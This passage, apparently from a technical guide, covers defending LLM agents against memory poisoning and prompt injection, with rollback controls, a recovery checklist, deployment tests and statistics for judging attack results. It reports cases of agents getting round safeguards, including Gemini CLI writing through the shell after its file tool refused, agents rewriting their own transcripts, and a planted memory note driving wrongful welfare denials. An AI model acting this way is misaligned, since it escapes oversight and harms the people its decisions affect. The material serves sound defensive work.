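Ding and colleagues explain that repeats are harder to detect with language models because an agent may word its request slightly differently after a restore, so an outside service treats a retried payment as a new one. Of the 435 works in their survey, only 27 offered any way to roll back.

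*ACRFence* (2026) proposes a log of irreversible tool calls that survives the restore. When the restored agent makes a call, a small language model compares it with the log:

- If the call has the same meaning as an earlier one, the system returns the recorded result without repeating the action.
- If the call differs in something important, such as the recipient, the system blocks it and requires the agent to start an explicitly separate branch.
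- If the call would reuse a credential that the agent has already spent, the system warns the agent before it tries.

Using a model removes the need to write rules for every tool, but the protection then depends on the model's judgement. For payments, a fixed comparison of vendor, invoice number and amount would be easier to trust.

Preventing a repeat doesn't repair the original harm. If the email told the vendor that its account had changed, somebody should send a correction. If it revealed the payment limit, no label can make that limit secret from the vendor again, but the company can set a new limit. Any reply from the vendor is an input that resulted from the original email, so the monitor should link the two in its provenance record. Holding an action until someone can check it is better than correcting it later. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites work in which a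 holding area for outside actions reduced irreversible mistakes.

### A checklist for returning payment authority

The order matters, because an agent that gets its authority back too early could act on something the company has not yet removed.

1. Keep every payment on hold. Block new work under the affected permissions, and get confirmation from the bank and other services about any jobs they have already accepted.
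2. Use the provenance record to find the first step at which the email entered, and check that no earlier copy reached an agent.
3. Raise M3's revocation counter, and finish removing or quarantining M3 and the old versions of M4 and M5.
4. Recursively revoke permissions that users granted because of the email, keeping those with earlier independent support.
5. List every outside action since step 180. Send any necessary corrections, and put the list where a restore cannot erase it.
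6. End the sessions of all three agents, including their histories, summaries, pending plans and cached computations. Close the old history so that nobody can resume from it.
7. Give the payments agent a new context with the task, M1, M2 and the list of completed payments. If it needs more of its earlier work, replay the steps from 180 without the email and without repeating outside actions.
8. Apply the current policy and permissions, not the versions saved with the checkpoint.
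9. Recompute the agent's label from everything in its new context. If any item is untrusted or has no recorded origin, keep requiring approval for each payment.
10. If the label is trusted, let the agent pay the account in M1 within the limit in M2.

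## Testing whether a deployment is protected

A proof covers a design, but the installed software may not follow that design, as happened with Trojan Hippo's policy. Judging a deployment therefore requires testing the running system, and these six tests cover its main parts.

| Test | Observation that means failure | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Seek an unmediated write path | The store changes without a matching record in the gate's log | The write paths tested all go through the gate |
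| 2. Submit wrong labels | The gate assigns more trust or more readers than the channel justifies | Senders on the channels tested cannot choose their own labels |
| 3. Run pairs that differ only in untrusted content | Protected state differs by more than it does between identical runs | The content tested did not influence protected state |
| 4. Follow a derived entry across sessions | The entry loses its low label or the link to its source | Labels and provenance survive rewriting, storage and retrieval |
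| 5. Remove a source and look for its influence | Agents behave differently from agents that never had the source | Removal reached whatever affects the tasks tested |
| 6. Measure blocked work and added cost | Losses exceed a limit set before the test | The monitor is usable for the work tested |

The tester should use a copy of the deployment, with harmless markers instead of real attacks and payments. In some runs, a script should replace the model. The script issues tool calls regardless of what the model would decide, so these runs test the software around the model. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did this with three command-line coding agents: Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. In Claude Code, a scripted shell command reached an internal server. The real model didn't try to reach the server in any of five runs, so testing only with the real model would have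 missed the gap.

### Write paths and labels

In the first test, a scripted agent with the same credentials as the payments agent tries to change M1 by every route in the inventory, including the shell, background jobs, restores and deletions. The tester checks changes in the store against the gate's log and confirms that each attempt took place, since a command that crashed doesn't show that the write was blocked. As in the Mediated Write-Path trials, a refused write should leave no trace in the store.

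Even in Gemini CLI's most permissive mode, its file tool blocked writes outside the project folder. But in all five runs with a real model, the agent wrote the file through the shell, four times after the file tool had rejected the write. The test also needs a log that the agent cannot change. In their most permissive modes, Claude Code and Codex CLI could rewrite their own transcripts, so a transcript cannot serve as that log.

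For the second test, the tester submits false claims of origin: an email that names the registry as its source, a write request with "trusted" already filled in, a report under another agent's name, and an extra line in a saved session. The tester then checks the labels the gate assigned. When Li and colleagues added a forged record to a saved session, each of the three products loaded it as a user message in all eight of its runs. They also had a sub-agent forge the sender's name in its report. Claude Code and Gemini CLI kept the forgery distinguishable from a real sender line, but Codex CLI did not.

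Tests should also cover attacks from legitimate accounts. In *SMSR* (2026), a signature check on memory entries stopped every attack that lacked a valid signature. Attackers with valid credentials succeeded in 93% to 100% of trials, and a second defence only reduced this to 37.8% for a single planted entry. The payments company should log in to a test copy of the registry as a vendor and see whether it can change a field that the gate labels as trusted.

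### Paired runs

In the third test, the tester starts two copies of the store in the same state and gives them the same events, except that M3 contains different text in each. The tester then compares the copies' trusted entries and payments. Leaving M3 out of one copy's events tests the stricter deletion version of noninterference.

With scripted agents, any difference is a failure. The scripts have to react to the email, for example by copying its account number wherever the gate lets them, because scripts that ignored it would pass on any system. *Testing Noninterference, Quickly* (Hriţcu, Lampropoulos and colleagues, 2014) describes a tool that automated such comparisons for small programs that differed only in secret values. The tool found counterexamples for more than 45 bugs, including a missing no-sensitive-upgrade check. Testing the unwinding conditions, which apply to single steps,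 could find bugs much faster than comparing final results. Either kind of test can miss a counterexample, so passing does not prove that a system is secure.

Real models add variation unrelated to the email. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, ran the same 400 attacks twice on an agent using Llama-3.1-8B. They changed only Python's hash seed, which affected the order of the agent's tool list, and 59 outcomes changed. Across seven agents, a new seed changed up to 17% of outcomes, but the changes partly cancelled out, so the overall attack rate moved by at most five percentage points.

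The tester should therefore measure a floor first, by repeating runs with nothing changed. For two conditions a and b, the influence of switching between them is

I(a, b) = (number of cases whose outcome differs) / (number of cases with a valid outcome in both runs).

An influence above the floor is evidence of a real effect, but an influence at the floor does not rule one out. Suppose the agent makes a payment in 50% of runs with one email and 60% with the other. Two runs with the first email disagree half the time (2 × 0.5 × 0.5), and so do two runs with different emails (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6). So the tester has to compare how often each outcome occurs with each email over many runs. *PACE* (2026) gives a suitable target for secrecy. If two contexts differ only in a secret, no observer should be able to distinguish their outputs by more than a margin δ. The same target works for payments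 when the contexts differ only in M3.

The result also depends on what the test counts as a difference between runs. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) describes paired runs with identical seeds, where an attack counts only if the clean run ended in a careful action and the poisoned run ended in the attacker's chosen one. This measures one kind of harm well, but it would miss an email that only delayed a payment.

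### Following an entry and removing its source

In the fourth test, the tester sends an email with a harmless but recognisable claim, lets the agents summarise it, and ends their sessions. After some ordinary work, a new session starts a task that needs the summary. At each stage the tester reads the entry's label and links from the gate's records, and checks whether the claim affected a protected action.

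*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) separates the share of attacks that reach memory from the share of those that then influence a later session. If 40% of attacks reach memory and half of those influence a later session, 20% of attacks succeed overall. In the payments store, the gate may accept M4 at a low label, so reaching memory is not in itself a failure.

The test has to run long enough to catch attacks that persist across tasks. In *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026), several attacks still had high success rates after five harmless tasks. The test also needs a realistic load. In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a memory service recovered all 50 four-step chains of derived entries, at a median of 0.29 seconds per step, but earlier runs had lost chains because the service rejected writes above ten per second.

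For the fifth test, the tester removes M3 using the company's normal procedure and sets up a control copy that never received it. The tester searches both copies, including caches and transcripts, then gives their agents the same tasks and compares what they do. In all three coding agents that Li and colleagues tested, deleting a memory file left its text in the session transcript.

Searching for M3's account number finds copies of the number, but it would not detect a summary that reads "the registry's details may be out of date" or the analyst's omission of a warning. Behavioural audits of forgetting had the same problem. Filters on incoming text have a similar weakness. In *SMSR*, a heuristic filter let through every attack written as fluent company policy without forbidden keywords.

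A string search is much better suited to detecting a leaked password. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports no leaks in 15,000 attacks when ordinary application code checked outputs for such secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed.

### Blocked work and added cost

The sixth test uses a sample of the company's real tasks, including some that need outside material. The tester runs them with and without the monitor and records completed tasks, wrongly blocked actions, approval requests, delays and model costs. These measurements matter because an agent can have a low attack rate just by doing very little. In *Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks* (2026), memory poisoning within a session succeeded in 66.9% to 92.8% of cases, depending on the framework. OpenClaw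 had the lowest rate, but also the lowest accuracy on clean tasks. Bounite and Iklassov found that where a defence clearly reduced attacks, 35% to 69% of the stopped attacks ended with the agent calling no tool.

The checks usually take little time. In *SuperLocalMemory 4.0*, a fully governed write took a median of 11 milliseconds, and committing the journal accounted for more than a quarter of that. The databases were on a temporary filesystem, so writes to a permanent disk would take longer. A company is likely to lose more to blocked tasks and time spent on approvals than to the checks.

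### Reading a result of no attacks

If attacks succeed independently with probability p, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

For zero successes in 1,320 trials, the bound is about 0.23%, so 1,000 further attempts could still produce about two successes. The bound varies slightly with the method used. *NetInjectBench* (2026) uses the Wilson interval and reports an upper bound of 1.58% for zero successes in 240 trials. The same method gives 0.29% for zero in 1,320.

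The figure of 1,320 counts APPA's protected episodes, which were not independent because each of the 44 task designs ran 30 times. If all 30 runs of a design were certain to end the same way, there would be only 44 independent results and the bound would be about 6.6%. The effective number of independent results lies between 44 and 1,320, and neither bound covers kinds of attack that the 44 designs leave out. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) corrects for this kind of clustering and, as a result, downgrades part of its own evidence to "directional".

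A zero may also mean that the attack never had a chance to work:

- **The agent avoided the bad source.** In *SINGED* (2026), seven models never triggered a harmful program when they could choose among several. When the harmful program was the only choice, they triggered it in 55 of 175 runs.
- **The attack was too weak.** Kravchenko and colleagues left AgentDojo out of their tests because current models resisted its attacks without any defence.
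- **The run failed.** Bounite and Iklassov found runs in which the server had rejected every request, and the benchmark reported an attack success rate of 0%. Such runs should count as inconclusive.
- **The scoring was too narrow.** In *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026), two methods of judging the same 14,560 runs put partial compliance at 2.0% and 7.3%.

An unprotected control group, in which the same attacks succeed, deals with most of these problems.

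Fixed attacks do not show how well a defence resists an attacker who has studied it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) broke 12 defences, most of them with attack success rates above 90%, although most had originally reported rates near zero. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), defences that did well against fixed attacks let through up to 50.0% of adaptive ones, on cases chosen because they were vulnerable. Rewording an email does not change the label a gate gives it, so an adaptive test of a gate should focus on forged origins, approval requests and overlooked write paths.

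### How deployed agents compare with operating systems

Coding agents now manage files, processes and stored data, much as an operating system does. In an October 2026 comparison, Li and colleagues looked for agent equivalents of 116 protection and system mechanisms from operating-system textbooks. They found that 65 were missing, including six of the eight for persistent state, and only 11 worked in essentially the same way. For another 26, the function existed, but its protection depended on the model following instructions or on a check that another route bypassed.

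For 84 of the 116, the researchers based their verdict only on an analysis of documentation and design. Their thirteen experiments covered 25 mechanisms. The results matched the analysis for 16, made it more precise for seven and changed the verdict for two, from missing to present but weak. The researchers chose mechanisms they could test safely, used one model throughout and did not measure how often attacks succeed. The count therefore helps show where protection is lacking, but is of little use for judging the risk of a particular product.

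*The Containment Gap* (Hossain, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) examined three agent frameworks, LangChain, AutoGPT and the OpenAI Agents SDK, for six protections. These included limits on tools, checks on memory writes and authenticated messages between agents. No framework provided any of the six by default, and none offered checks on memory writes even as an option.

They then built a simulated welfare agent with LangChain and planted one false policy note in its memory, with an instruction to deny low-income applicants from Region B. With a small model, the agent wrongly denied every eligible Region B applicant it processed after the note, raising the region's wrongful denial rate to 88.9%. With more complex eligibility rules and GPT-4o-mini, overall accuracy fell only from 92.5% to 90.0%, while wrongful denials in Region B rose from 25.0% to 87.5%. A company that monitored only overall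 accuracy could easily miss this, so the paired test should compare individual decisions.

A validator that checked each write's source and looked for suspicious patterns eliminated the targeted errors in most set-ups and took about 0.016 milliseconds per write. With GPT-4o-mini and the complex rules, 16.7% of the targeted decisions were still wrong. The researchers acknowledge that rewording could get past the pattern check. They ran only LangChain, so their verdicts on the other two frameworks are based on documentation, source code and published studies.

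### Microsoft's and Amazon's guidance on agent memory

Both companies recommend some controls that resemble a reference monitor and others that depend on reading content. Microsoft's *Secure agentic AI systems* advises developers to record the source, identity, time and model version of every memory entry, and to separate users and agents with fixed access controls. Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) warns against relying on prompts as a security boundary. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, however, classifiers look for malicious instructions and remove them before a memory write, and another check compares the write with the user's intent.

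Amazon's cloud division, AWS, is more explicit that every write path needs validation. Its *AGENTSEC01-BP02 Validate and sanitize memory inputs* lists user input, tool results, messages between agents and automatic summaries as separate paths. The validation relies heavily on Guardrails, a service that scans text for attacks and forbidden topics. AWS's *Secure agent memory and state* introduces a single pipeline for all write paths only at the fourth of five maturity levels.

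| Requirement | Microsoft | AWS |
|---|---|---|
| Check every access | Authorise callers and log every memory operation | Validate every write path |
| Prevent tampering | Fixed access controls outside the model | Access policies outside the agent, but some content checks may run in the agent's own code |
| Keep the mechanism small enough to verify | Possible for access controls, not for classifiers | Possible for access policies and format checks, not for semantic scanning |
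| Decide without judging the text | Partly, since classifiers also inspect writes and retrieved memories | Partly, since Guardrails also inspects writes |

The exception in AWS's second row applies when an agent writes directly through AWS's programming library. AWS suggests validating the text in the agent's code because it is simpler, but an agent that can change or bypass that code can skip the check. AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP01 Implement memory isolation and integrity controls* also recommends adding a cryptographic code to sensitive entries. The cryptographic code reveals later tampering, but it would not detect a fraudulent email that was stored unchanged.

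In their advice on memory writes, neither Microsoft nor AWS requires a summary to inherit the lowest trust level among its inputs, although Microsoft's Agent Framework can track labels this way. AWS lets operators restrict which roles may create memory events, so they could give that permission only to the gate and have it fill in the origin fields that Microsoft recommends.
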